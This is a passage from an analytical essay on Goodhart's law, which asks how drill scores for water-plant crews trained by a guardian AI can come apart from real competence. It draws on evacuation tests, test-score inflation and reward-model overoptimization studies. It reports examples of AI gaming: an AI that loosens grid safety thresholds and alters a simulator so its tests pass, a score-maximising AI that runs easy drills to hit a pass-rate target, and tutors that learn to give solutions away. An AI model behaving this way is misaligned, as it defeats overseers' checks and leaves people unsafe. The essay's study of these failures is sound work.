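A drill score can't have an infinite tail, because it stops at 100. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded quantities are never strictly heavy-tailed but can behave as if they were over the range that matters. A drill score would behave this way if a rare fault could change it enough to hide the crew's ability completely. For example, a backup controller that nobody switched off might restart the pumps, or an assessor might file another crew's mark sheet.

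Suppose such a fault occurs in 1% of drills and gives a score of 100 regardless of competence. Without faults, only about 0.23% of districts in the example would reach 100. Roughly four out of five perfect scores would therefore come from faults, and a district with a perfect score would have an expected competence of about 64, lower than the 75 expected for a district that scored 90. Capping the scores doesn't help, because the errors collect at the cap.

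Measuring the best crews more accurately can make top scores less informative. Thomas and Kwa's essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a counterexample that applies well to drills. Suppose the scores of crews within 10 points of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 20, and all other scores are exact. Almost all scores of 100 or more then come from these middling crews, whose expected competence is about 63. If every crew's score were subject to errors this large, the expected competence of top scorers would be about 70, because some of them would be excellent crews that were also lucky.

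Overseers could not learn how heavy the error's tail is from drill scores alone, since a score doesn't show how much of it is error. Audit trials would help, but 40 of them would have a 67% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of drills. Overseers would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Kwa and colleagues had far more data when they examined reward models, which score AI-written text by how much people are likely to approve of it. Most of their results looked light-tailed, but one set of 30,000 scores was ambiguous. They also couldn't observe the errors directly and had to infer what they were like from the scores.

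*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because developers cannot write down the true goal and so cannot know how the error behaves. The paper is about general-purpose AI meant to satisfy human preferences, and its argument is weaker for a water plant, where the goal is fairly clear and audit trials can sample it. But sampling reveals much more about ordinary errors than about the rare ones that dominate the highest scores. Overseers would probably learn more by investigating every perfect score than by estimating the tail of the error distribution.

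### What a well-meaning AI can do

A well-meaning AI would face all of these errors too, because they come from selecting on a noisy score, whatever the motive. It could reduce the damage by discounting the scores. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is a belief about the likely values held before seeing the estimate, and only then choosing. The formula for expected competence does this, using a prior centred on the average of 60.

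Discounting corrects the forecast for each programme, but it can change their ranking only if some have been tested more than others. For example, a programme that scores 90 in one drill has an expected value of 75, while one that averages 85 over four drills has an expected value of 80, so the AI should prefer the second programme despite its lower score.

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that somebody has to supply the prior, and a bad prior gives a bad correction. The AI can partly answer this by estimating the average and spread from all the districts' scores, as the *SAGE* researchers did with their prompts. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their version of the correction reduced bias at Meta Platforms and performed well even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. *Estimation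 accuracy in the psychological sciences* explains a more general result, which Charles Stein proved in 1956: for three or more averages, some biased estimator always has a lower total squared error than the raw figures. But some individual estimates can still get worse, and discounting will underrate a truly exceptional crew.

With a second independent measurement, the AI can correct for luck without a prior. It can choose a programme using one set of drills and estimate the programme's value from a separate set. Geneticists do this when they repeat a study. *The projack* describes ten genetic markers for psoriasis that were among the most significant of 480,000 in an initial scan. In a larger replication, all ten showed a weaker link with the disease, although the marker with the strongest initial link weakened comparatively little.

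Splitting a fixed number of drills in this way leaves the AI with less data for choosing. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, a form of splitting gave the least biased estimates when options were similar, while the raw scores did best when options differed greatly. The raw scores were also the best guide to which option to choose. An AI with few drills might therefore use all of them to pick a programme, then hold new drills to find out how good that programme is. It would have to retest the high scorers, even though it has the least obvious reason to doubt them.

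Even then, after four drills, a district's true competence still varies around the estimate with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Overseers who read the raw numbers would make a larger mistake. If the mandate requires the AI to report drill scores, it can truthfully report a 90 while its own estimate is 75. If it reports 75 instead, the overseers have to trust its prior, which they can't check from the number alone. They could check it by ordering another drill for the district themselves, with a different fault and assessor.

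## Extremal failure: drills pushed beyond the range where they predict survival

Repeating a drill reduces the effect of luck on its score, but even an accurate score can mislead. A crew that consistently finishes an exercise in ten minutes may be worse prepared than one that takes half an hour. This is extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two forms. In "model insufficiency", people learn a simple relationship between metric and goal from ordinary cases, and it fails in extreme ones. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes beyond some point, so even a perfect understanding of ordinary cases would not help predict extreme ones.

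### The restart-time curve

Suppose the water plant measures how long a crew takes to bring one treatment line back by hand, a shorter exercise than the full restart. Crews have so far taken between 30 and 60 minutes, and the faster ones have been better because they know where the valves are and what to do next. The overseers use audit trials to work out a rule that a crew's percentage chance of delivering safe water in a real failure is 110 minus its time in minutes. The example and its numbers are illustrative.

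Suppose the true relationship, with t as the time in minutes, is

Chance of safe water (%) = 110 − t − 70 × (10 ÷ t)³

The last term is the damage done by haste. It subtracts a third of a point for a 60-minute crew, less than 3 points for a 30-minute crew, and 70 points for a 10-minute crew. Nobody would notice the first two losses in noisy drill results.

| Restart time (minutes) | Chance under the overseers' rule | True chance |
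|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 65% | 64% |
| 30 | 80% | 77% |
| 20 | 90% | 81% |
| 15 | 95% | 74% |
| 10 | 100% | 30% |

The true chance peaks at about 21 minutes. Below that, crews save time mainly by skipping contamination checks, or by starting with their tools already laid out beside the valves, which they would not have in a real failure. Overseers who picked the fastest crews would be picking the ones that do this. (If the AI laid out the tools to improve the times, the failure would also be causal.)

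Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same mistake in machine learning. A designer fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are small in the available data, and then the system uses that curve to search for extreme cases, where those terms are large. More drills at 10 minutes would only confirm that the crew takes 10 minutes. To correct the rule, the overseers would need to see how very fast crews do in audit trials.

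In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of a change in regime, the goal equals the metric plus one constant up to some threshold, and the metric plus a different constant above it. The measuring instrument can cause such a change. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the same reading then goes with more damage. At the plant, a monitor that samples the water every 15 minutes might completely miss contamination during a 10-minute restart. A change in the process being measured can also cause it. For example, wind speed is related to height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The loss of a guardian AI would be a large change in the process.

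### When everything fails together

In a drill, the AI stops running one treatment line but keeps running everything else. The crew can telephone a colleague or borrow an engineer from a neighbouring district, the roads are clear, and chemicals arrive on time. If the AI failed, the crew might lose all of this at once, because the AI also runs the telephones, snowploughs and deliveries, and the neighbouring district would need its own engineer.

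Ordinary drills would provide very little evidence about that situation. Suppose a crew relies on four kinds of support, and each is independently missing in 5% of drills. All four would be missing together in one drill out of 160,000. The plant could therefore have decades of records showing that crews cope well when the telephones fail or a delivery is late, but no record of how a crew copes when both happen while the lights are out and there is nobody to ask for help.

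This does not quite fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, in which pressure on the metric pushes the system into the new regime. Here the AI's failure does that, so the gap between drill scores and survival would exist even if nobody had tried to improve the scores. Optimisation can still widen the gap. An AI that searches thousands of training plans for the best drill results will tend to favour plans that rely on working telephones and quick deliveries, because relying on them helps in every drill and does no harm until the real failure.

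A close parallel would be a hospital that lost its computers for weeks after its staff had practised with paper charts, since records, test results and pharmacy orders could all fail together. Aircraft evacuation is a looser parallel because it is over in minutes, but it has a fixed target, and the times of some real evacuations are known.

### The 90-second evacuation test

Since 1967, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required manufacturers of new aircraft models with more than 44 passenger seats to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds. The FAA introduced the rule after a 1965 crash in Salt Lake City killed 43 people. In a full demonstration, volunteers leave a darkened cabin by its emergency lighting, with some doors blocked and bags, pillows and blankets in the aisles. Under rules dating from 1993, 40% of the volunteers must be women, a set share must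 be over 50, and none may be under 12. The cabin contains no smoke, and the rules do not require anyone to go back for a suitcase or stop to use a phone.

The Department of Transportation's Inspector General examined the test in *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020). The auditors read 40 investigation reports on evacuations between 2008 and 2018. Only seven had enough information to determine an evacuation time, and the times ranged from 57 seconds to about 5 minutes. The five evacuations that involved accidents all took longer than 90 seconds.

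One of those accidents happened in Chicago in October 2016, when an engine on an American Airlines jet failed and caught fire. The auditors estimated from the investigators' timeline that the 170 people on board took 2 minutes 11 seconds to get out. Flight attendants could not contact the cockpit, an engine was still running when passengers began to leave, and some passengers took their bags. Everyone survived, with one serious injury.

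The auditors criticised the FAA for generally updating its standards only after accidents, most recently one in 1991. It had not studied how much hand luggage slows people down, and it left manufacturers to keep the data from their own tests. The FAA accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to collect data on real evacuations and to keep better records of the tests. But it argued that the auditors had overstated the importance of the 90-second test, which it called "a benchmark, under a specific set of conditions". It said that people in a real accident need to get out before the cabin becomes deadly, and that its rules on fire-resistant materials, lighting and slides had given them more time.

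That is a fair defence of the FAA's wider safety record, but also an admission that evacuation times in the test do not predict those in an accident. The FAA (2022) later told Congress that an advisory committee had reviewed more than 290 evacuations over ten years, and that the vast majority had succeeded. The committee also confirmed that nobody systematically collected data on evacuations too minor to count as accidents. It saw several cases of passengers fetching bags, but none in which anyone had measured the delay.

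Reform has been slow. A 2024 law requires the FAA to consider realistic conditions, including hand luggage, according to a letter from Senator Duckworth's office. In May, Senator Duckworth's office (2026) published another letter in which senators said they were still waiting for the agency to implement the law. In July, the FAA proposed a survey of passengers and cabin crew who have been through a real evacuation (PRIA, *FAA Seeks Passenger Stories From Plane Evacuations*, 2026). The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), has started a campaign urging passengers to leave their bags behind.

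### Different conditions or pressure on the score?

Simulations can change the conditions of an evacuation while keeping the aircraft the same. Galea, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) did this for the FAA in *Investigating the Expanded Use of Modelling and Simulation for Evacuation Certifications*, using a typical single-aisle jet carrying 180 passengers and five crew. They ran each scenario 1,000 times, with a different permitted mix of passengers each time, and reported the time within which 95% of the evacuations finished.

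| Simulated conditions | Time for 95% of evacuations |
|---|---|
| Official test | 71.3 seconds |
| Passengers use their nearest exit | 90.1 seconds |
| A different half of the exits is open | 94.7 seconds |
| Both changes | 127.7 seconds |

The official test uses one exit from each pair, which spreads people along the cabin. In accidents, both front doors may be usable while the rear ones are not, and people can't move up a single narrow aisle fast enough to keep both doors in constant use. Passengers in accidents also tend to head for the nearest exit, which for most of them is a small, slow one over the wing. When a quarter of the passengers also tried to fetch their luggage, the median evacuation time was about 135 seconds, twice the median under test conditions.

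These figures come from a model, and the full range of human behaviour in a fire is much harder to simulate than the width of an aisle. For the official test, the model gave plausible times of 63 to 77 seconds, compared with an estimate of 76.9 seconds based on a real demonstration with a similar aircraft. Nobody in the simulation was trying to improve a score, so the extra 56 seconds in the worst row of the table come entirely from different conditions. Galea and colleagues point out that regulators meant the test as an artificial benchmark for comparing aircraft, not a forecast of how an evacuation would go.

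The real test shows signs of pressure too. Manufacturers choose the seat spacing, and the auditors found that only one of the 30 demonstration reports that mentioned it had all the seats 28 inches apart. Almost all the other demonstrations used wider spacing, in some cases up to 38 inches. Manufacturers may also replace a demonstration with calculations from earlier data. One manufacturer used data about 12 years old, which showed people getting through a door in under 90 seconds, although data about 3 years old was available and showed that they could not. Another left out the flight attendants' exit times because their final check of the cabin had made the total longer. Its report on the original test gave the reason that crews would not make that check in an unplanned emergency.

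The auditors did not establish why manufacturers made these choices. The choices are also not strictly extremal failures, because picking favourable data exploits noise or changes the measurement. The evacuation test is therefore good evidence that a drill can fail to predict a real event because the conditions differ, but weaker evidence that pushing a score to an extreme makes it a worse predictor.

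### Overoptimisation in AI training

AI training offers better evidence on pressure, because researchers can increase it step by step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which predict how people will rate AI-written text. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used one large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results against the gold one.

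At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising and the gold score fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly that gain turns into a loss. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the answers could move further before the gold score fell.

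Gao and colleagues thought extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible for the decline, since normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall. Their suggested mechanism resembles the restart-time curve. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long. They did not prove this explanation, and heavy-tailed errors could also cause a decline. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment did not measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

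Nobody has measured α or β for a water plant, so the formula can't be applied to one. But events would probably follow the same order. The score and the goal improve together for a while, which gives people reason to trust the score, and later only the score improves. Overseers who watched only the score would see no sign of the change.

### Stopping short of the maximum

An obvious remedy is to aim for good scores instead of the best possible ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this idea a mathematical basis. Their AI pursues a proxy for what its designer wants, and it chooses a mix of plans that maximises

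λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a starting mix of plans)

The starting mix represents what the designer could get without the AI's knowledge of the world, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The AI stays close to the starting mix when λ is small and does whatever scores highest when λ is very large.

They prove that an AI under no such limit will fall below a safety threshold unless the proxy contains a huge amount of information about the designer's wishes. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which says that if some of the starting plans are better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the AI does better than the starting mix. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for a power grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns,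 so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A weaker AI could not have done this and would have left the grid roughly as it was.

The first result depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome tells the AI nothing about most others. This is less plausible for a water plant, where an AI that knows contaminated water is bad in one case can infer that it is bad in the rest. Goldilocks' law establishes only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them or guarantee that a particular proxy, such as restart time, has a level of pressure that is both safe and useful.

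Overseers could still apply the idea by giving no extra credit for a line restart faster than 30 minutes, the edge of the range they have checked. On the illustrative curve, stopping there loses about 4 points compared with the best possible time, while pushing on to 10 minutes would lose more than 50. The overseers would not need to know exactly where the peak was, which would take many trials to find. By a standard calculation, they would need roughly 1,700 audit trials at each speed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30-minute and 20-minute crews, but only about 14 at each speed to tell 30-minute crews from 10-minute ones.

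Capping the credit for one metric can shift optimization to another. The evacuation test already has a cap, since an aircraft that empties in 70 seconds gets no more credit than one that takes the permitted 90. But a manufacturer with 20 seconds to spare can add seats, and the auditors found that 19 of the 29 certifications by calculation had increased an aircraft's capacity. The Boeing 777 went from 440 passengers to 550, with an extra pair of exits. An AI that had to reach a 90% drill pass rate and also save money could use up the safety margin without maximizing the pass rate, by cutting training until crews only just reached 90%.

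Stopping short also doesn't address the change of regime, since a crew that takes a sensible 30 minutes with working telephones may still be helpless without them. The overseers would have to test under several sets of conditions, as Galea and colleagues propose for aircraft. Their preferred scheme keeps the live test, adds simulated accidents, and requires both the live time and a weighted average of all the times to be under 90 seconds. The weights would let regulators rely less on simulations they trusted less.

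But like an average restart time, this average can hide the worst case. With a live time of 76.9 seconds and the four simulated times in the table, the combined time would be 86.4 seconds if regulators gave the live test half the weight and split the rest equally among the simulations. The aircraft would pass even though it took more than 90 seconds in three of the four simulations. Overseers of a guardian AI would do better to require a pass in each set of conditions, as shipping regulators do with simulated evacuations of passenger ships.

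### What a well-meaning AI could foresee

A well-meaning AI should be able to prevent most of the damage shown on the restart-time curve. It would know why the contamination checks matter and could see that reaching 10 minutes required skipping them. A score-maximising AI might know this equally well and, without deceiving anybody, carry on because nothing in the recorded time would give it a reason to stop.

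The AI would also know better than anyone which services depended on it. It could list everything a crew would lose without it, design drills that withheld several kinds of support at once, and simulate the combinations too dangerous to try. If it reported a 95% pass rate, it could add that the telephones had worked during every drill.

The AI would find people's behaviour much harder to predict. Everything it had learned about how they act would come from a world in which it was running, and surprise alone can change how even trained pilots perform. The longer it had protected people successfully, the older and scarcer the evidence from before it was running would be.

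An AI's good intentions could also make the drills less realistic. The FAA leaves smoke out of evacuation tests partly because it might injure the volunteers, and its tests of seat spacing used only able-bodied adults under 60, in line with ethical standards for human testing. An AI that cared about the district would have similar reasons not to cut off the water, telephones and ambulances on a freezing night to see how people managed. It might limit the drill to a few hours in mild weather and stay on standby, and the crew would know it was there.

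## Causal failure: raising scores without raising skill

A crew that knows the AI is standing by during a drill will probably stay calmer than it would in a real failure, and so score better. The AI has then raised the score without teaching the crew anything. This is causal Goodhart, which occurs only when someone acts to change the score instead of just using it to choose.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure can happen without any uncertainty or mistake about how the metric relates to the goal. In their example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be correct at first, but enough windmills in one area can change the wind there and make the model wrong.

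### Where the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can act: a cause shared by the metric and the goal, a step leading from the goal to the metric, and the metric itself.

Careful reading and calmness under observation help the water plant's crews in drills, and would also help them in a real failure. Suppose the AI teaches these general test-taking skills to every crew. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a teacher teaches pupils such skills before two related tests. The pupils may do better on both, but their scores on the two tests will probably correlate less, because they no longer differ much in test-taking skill.

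The same would happen to the drill score. Suppose test-taking skill varies between crews with a standard deviation of 10 points and adds equally to the drill score and to competence. Luck adds another 10 points of variation to the score, and knowledge the drill doesn't test adds another 10 to competence. The correlation between score and competence is then 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. If the course halves the spread in test-taking skill, the correlation falls to 25 ÷ 125, or 0.2. The crews are better prepared, but their scores are a much weaker guide to which crew the overseers should put on call for the winter. Repeating the course would achieve little, since what the crews now lack is knowledge of the plant.

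The AI could instead act on a step between skill and score. A skilled crew scores well because it makes few mistakes, and the AI can reduce mistakes without improving anyone's skill. It might build a practice plant with colour-coded valves and self-priming pumps, perhaps to prevent injuries. Beginners would then restart the plant about as well as experts and get similarly high scores.

Simplifying only the practice plant would be a failure, because the drill score would rise with no benefit to the district. If the AI made the same changes at the real plant, and they worked without the AI, the district would be safer because its operators would need less skill to restore the water.

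Lowering the certificate's pass mark changes the metric directly. Suppose 100 candidates' exam scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Lowering the pass mark from 80 to 60 raises the number who get a certificate from about 16 to about 84, and the average score of certificate holders falls from 85 to 73. The AI might announce the change and give a good reason for it, such as a shortage of night-shift operators. The certification count would still be accurate, but anyone who compared it with last year's would think the district had gained 68 competent people.

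American schools have had many such breaks. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) looked at how state test scores changed between successive national tests from 2009 to 2024. They could treat only 64% of the possible state trends as comparable, meaning no one had reported a change in the scale or the pass marks. From 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted new tests, the figure was 17%. States can have good reasons for replacing a test, but each replacement makes it harder to see whether children are learning more.

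### Practice for a predictable emergency

Rehearsal is harder to recognise as a causal failure, because people who rehearse do learn something. NRC staff worried that teams coached through "dress rehearsals" for nuclear drills might learn the drill better than the job. Experiments with airline pilots suggest that the difference between drill and job performance can be large.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*). According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the researchers first presented the emergencies as pilots practise them in training, and all 18 pilots responded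 correctly every time. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. An assessor who used only the familiar versions would have given every pilot full marks.

Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the unfamiliar events had surprised the pilots. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) did check, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, a briefing and a short practice session on recovering from stalls, in which the wings suddenly lose lift. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half the pilots had the expected stall first.

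In the expected version, the researchers told the pilots they would stall as they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, they led the pilots to believe a different experiment, on illusions of movement, had begun. They then set off the stall while the pilots were looking down to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle. The pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 in the expected version and 8.4 in the surprise version.

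| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the standard, expected stall | Pilots who met it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded fully to the stall warning and avoided another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help push the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

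Fourteen pilots met fewer of the standards when surprised, and none met more. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although looking away from the instruments probably accounts for part of the delay. All the pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. The practice session was too short to make them fully proficient, so Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would protect pilots against surprise.

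This experiment combined distraction with surprise, so we can't tell how much each contributed. For a drill, only the combined effect matters, because announcing the drill removes both. If an AI gave crews a week's notice of every drill so that they could arrange childcare, it would raise the pass rate without teaching them anything.

In 2018 the same team tested a remedy, again with 20 airline pilots. Two groups of ten spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. One group knew what would fail before each set of runs and repeated much the same problem several times. The other knew at first only that something would go wrong, and the researchers varied the timing, the side and the wind. In the main test, one engine began to lose power while the aircraft was accelerating for take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the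 ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of those with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

During practice, however, the unpredictable group had generally taken longer to identify the fault. An AI that compared the two courses by this measure would probably have chosen the one that left most pilots unable to land on the runway.

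The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the practice, the experiment gives no evidence about how long the benefit lasts. The groups did not differ significantly on an unrelated fault, a false airspeed reading. Varied practice helped pilots handle a new combination of familiar problems, but there is no good evidence that it helped with a problem they had never practised. A water crew that had practised many pump and valve failures might cope with both at once and still not know what to do if the water became contaminated.

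### A second test with no stakes

Education researchers detect gains of this kind by comparing scores on the test used to judge schools with scores on another test of similar skills that carries no rewards or penalties. If scores rise much more on the first test, they call the difference score inflation. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* reports considerable inflation in several American states, including some with quite different testing systems.

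The second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils. Daniel Koretz, who has studied score inflation for decades, described a Kentucky example to Education Week (2008). Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz concluded that the state gains were bogus, and said that parents care whether their children can read, not how well they do on the state test.

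Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. Suppose the water plant's manual covers 200 faults and a crew can handle 100 of them. The drills use the same 20 faults every year, and the crew can handle ten of these, so its score of 50% is accurate. The AI then teaches the crew the other ten. The crew now scores 100% but can handle only 110 of the 200 faults, or 55%, even though every lesson was useful and every fault in the drills came from the manual. A test on 20 faults drawn at random from the manual would give a score of about 55%.

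Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) measured a gap of this kind in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* Texas used its state test to evaluate teachers and principals, and students had to pass it to graduate from high school. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions each year, and the next year's questions closely resembled them in format and content. Between 1994 and 1998, average fourth-grade reading scores on this test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On the national NAEP test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Children in Texas had improved, though mostly no more than children elsewhere, and the state test overstated their improvement at least twofold.

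Children may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, such as NAEP. Klein and colleagues reply that any lack of effort should be fairly constant over time, so it should lower NAEP scores without much affecting how fast they rise. Overseers of a guardian AI could likewise compare changes in drill and audit scores instead of expecting the scores to match. A more serious difficulty is that NAEP and the state test may cover somewhat different skills, so pupils could truly improve at something that only the state test measures.

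A gap between the tests also doesn't show what caused it. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay critical of this research, argues that there is little evidence for coaching as the explanation and criticizes researchers for dismissing deliberate cheating by teachers. Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating, including in Texas, and note that scores can also rise because schools hold weaker pupils back a year. Similarly, if audit scores lagged behind drill scores, a district's overseers would know that the drills exaggerated the crews' progress, but they would have to investigate further to find out whether anyone had acted dishonestly.

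More recent gaps are smaller. reardon and colleagues estimate that state tests have overstated NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Over ten years with an unchanged test, that would add up to 0.25, roughly the benefit that Klein and colleagues cite for small classes in Tennessee. But reardon and colleagues treat the gap as descriptive, not as proof of inflation, since it could also arise because state tests more closely match what each state teaches.

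They also found that NAEP measures change imprecisely, although it usually tests about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade. Since 2015, only 38% of the variation between states in measured two-year changes has been real, and the rest was sampling error. A few audit trials at one water plant would probably be even less precise.

Overseers should therefore keep the drill scores, because an inflated score is still useful to someone who knows how much to discount it. For the years since 2015, a state's NAEP result alone estimated the true NAEP change with a typical error of 0.046 standard deviations. Reardon and colleagues reduced the error to 0.022 by combining that result with the state test, after correcting for the usual gap between the two and shrinking both towards the average. They based the correction on 327 pairs of trends, however. Overseers of a new mandate would have no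 such pairs, and would need to run audit trials in many districts before they could correct the scores in one.

### Designing the audit trial

An audit trial would do for the water plant what NAEP does for schools. It has to include faults that the crew has not rehearsed, and someone other than the AI has to choose them. Repeating the ordinary drill helps to separate ability from luck, but a crew that has memorised the drill will do well the second time too.

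NAEP covers a wide range of material by giving each pupil only some of the questions. Overseers could similarly give each of the six crews a different fault. They would learn more about how the whole district would cope but very little about any one crew, just as NAEP provides no results for individual pupils or schools.

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes a plan for "self-monitoring assessments", which build audit questions into the main test so that researchers can find score inflation at particular schools. At the plant, the overseers could add one fault of their own to every quarterly drill and leave it out of the pass rate. This would take fewer resources than a separate audit trial and would show whether a crew had learned more than the script. But the crew would still expect an emergency that day, so the overseers would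 also need some unannounced trials to measure the effect of surprise.

### An AI whose job is to train people

In 2017, before AI tutors that give away answers were common, Garrabrant could not think of a good example of causal failure in AI. Garrabrant wrote in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that most AI systems did not act in settings where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it. A guardian AI with a self-sufficiency mandate would act in a setting where the problem arises, because every lesson, practice plant and pass mark is an attempt to change people's results.

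Garrabrant's claim that the error is easy to avoid is more plausible. A very capable AI would know that lowering a pass mark doesn't teach anyone anything, and that practice on a simplified plant may not prepare people for the real one. If it wanted people to be competent, it would have no reason to count the resulting scores as progress.

The cause of people's competence is often less obvious. The pilots whose practice was unpredictable identified faults more slowly during training but did much better in the later test, so an AI that relied on training results could choose the worse course in good faith. Garrabrant recommends checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy. The AI could do this by randomly assigning crews to different kinds of practice and comparing them in audit trials. If one kind raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, the AI would need about 80 crews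 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six crews at one plant would be too few, but an AI that trained people in hundreds of districts could run the experiment.

A well-meaning AI that knew which training worked might still be unable to use it. If the mandate required a 90% pass rate every quarter, switching to unpredictable drills could make the AI miss that target, even if crews would be better prepared a year later. The AI could follow the rule, tell the overseers that it was making the training worse, and leave the decision to them. A score-maximising AI might run the same predictable drills because they were the easiest way to reach 90%. It would understand what it was doing and would not need to lie about it.

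Even a well-meaning AI with perfect understanding and complete freedom would make the scores less informative in one way. If it trained every crew well, the crews would become more similar in skill, and luck would account for more of the remaining differences in their scores. That is good for the district, provided the overseers stop using small differences in drill scores to decide who should be on call.

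## Experiments with AI tutors and assistants

Researchers have trained AI tutors by rewarding them for their students' test scores, though nobody has judged an AI by a town's drill pass rate. Other researchers have let people practise with an AI assistant, then tested them without it. The tutor experiments optimise the AI for a score but use simulated students. The assistant experiments use human learners, but most of the assistants were general-purpose chatbots that nobody had trained to raise those learners' scores.

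### A tutor rewarded for its student's answers

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), based mainly at ETH Zurich, trained a small language model to teach mathematics to another language model. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

1. The student model receives a problem that it solves between 1% and 60% of the time on its own.
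2. The tutor and student exchange up to 16 messages about it.
3. The student attempts the same problem several more times, with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the tutor's basic reward.
4. After eight such conversations on the problem, the training software adjusts the tutor towards the ones that earned the most.

A tutor can score well here simply by stating the answer. To discourage this, the researchers had AI judges read each conversation and subtracted a penalty, λ, if any judge found that the tutor had given the answer away or taught badly:

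Reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if any judge objects, otherwise 0)

Researchers trained a separate tutor for each of several penalties and tested each tutor on 500 new problems. A different AI model judged whether the tutor gave solutions away.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
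| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the rate at which the tutor gave solutions away. That tutor also produced the largest rise in the solve rate, so anyone who compared the trained tutors by their students' scores would have chosen the one that gave away the most solutions. Tutors trained with low penalties also learned to stop just short of giving the answer, for example by reducing a problem to a fragment like "2+3=?", even when instructed not to.

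The right penalty, λ, is hard to set. Suppose telling students the answer always produces a correct response, while good teaching produces one 60% of the time. Telling scores 1 − λ and teaching scores 0.6, so teaching scores higher only if λ is above 0.4. On a harder problem, where teaching works 30% of the time, λ has to be above 0.7. If the judges also miss half the cases of telling, it has to be above 1.4. Overseers who wanted to penalise a guardian AI for coaching crews during drills would need to know how hard the drills were and how often assessors missed the coaching.

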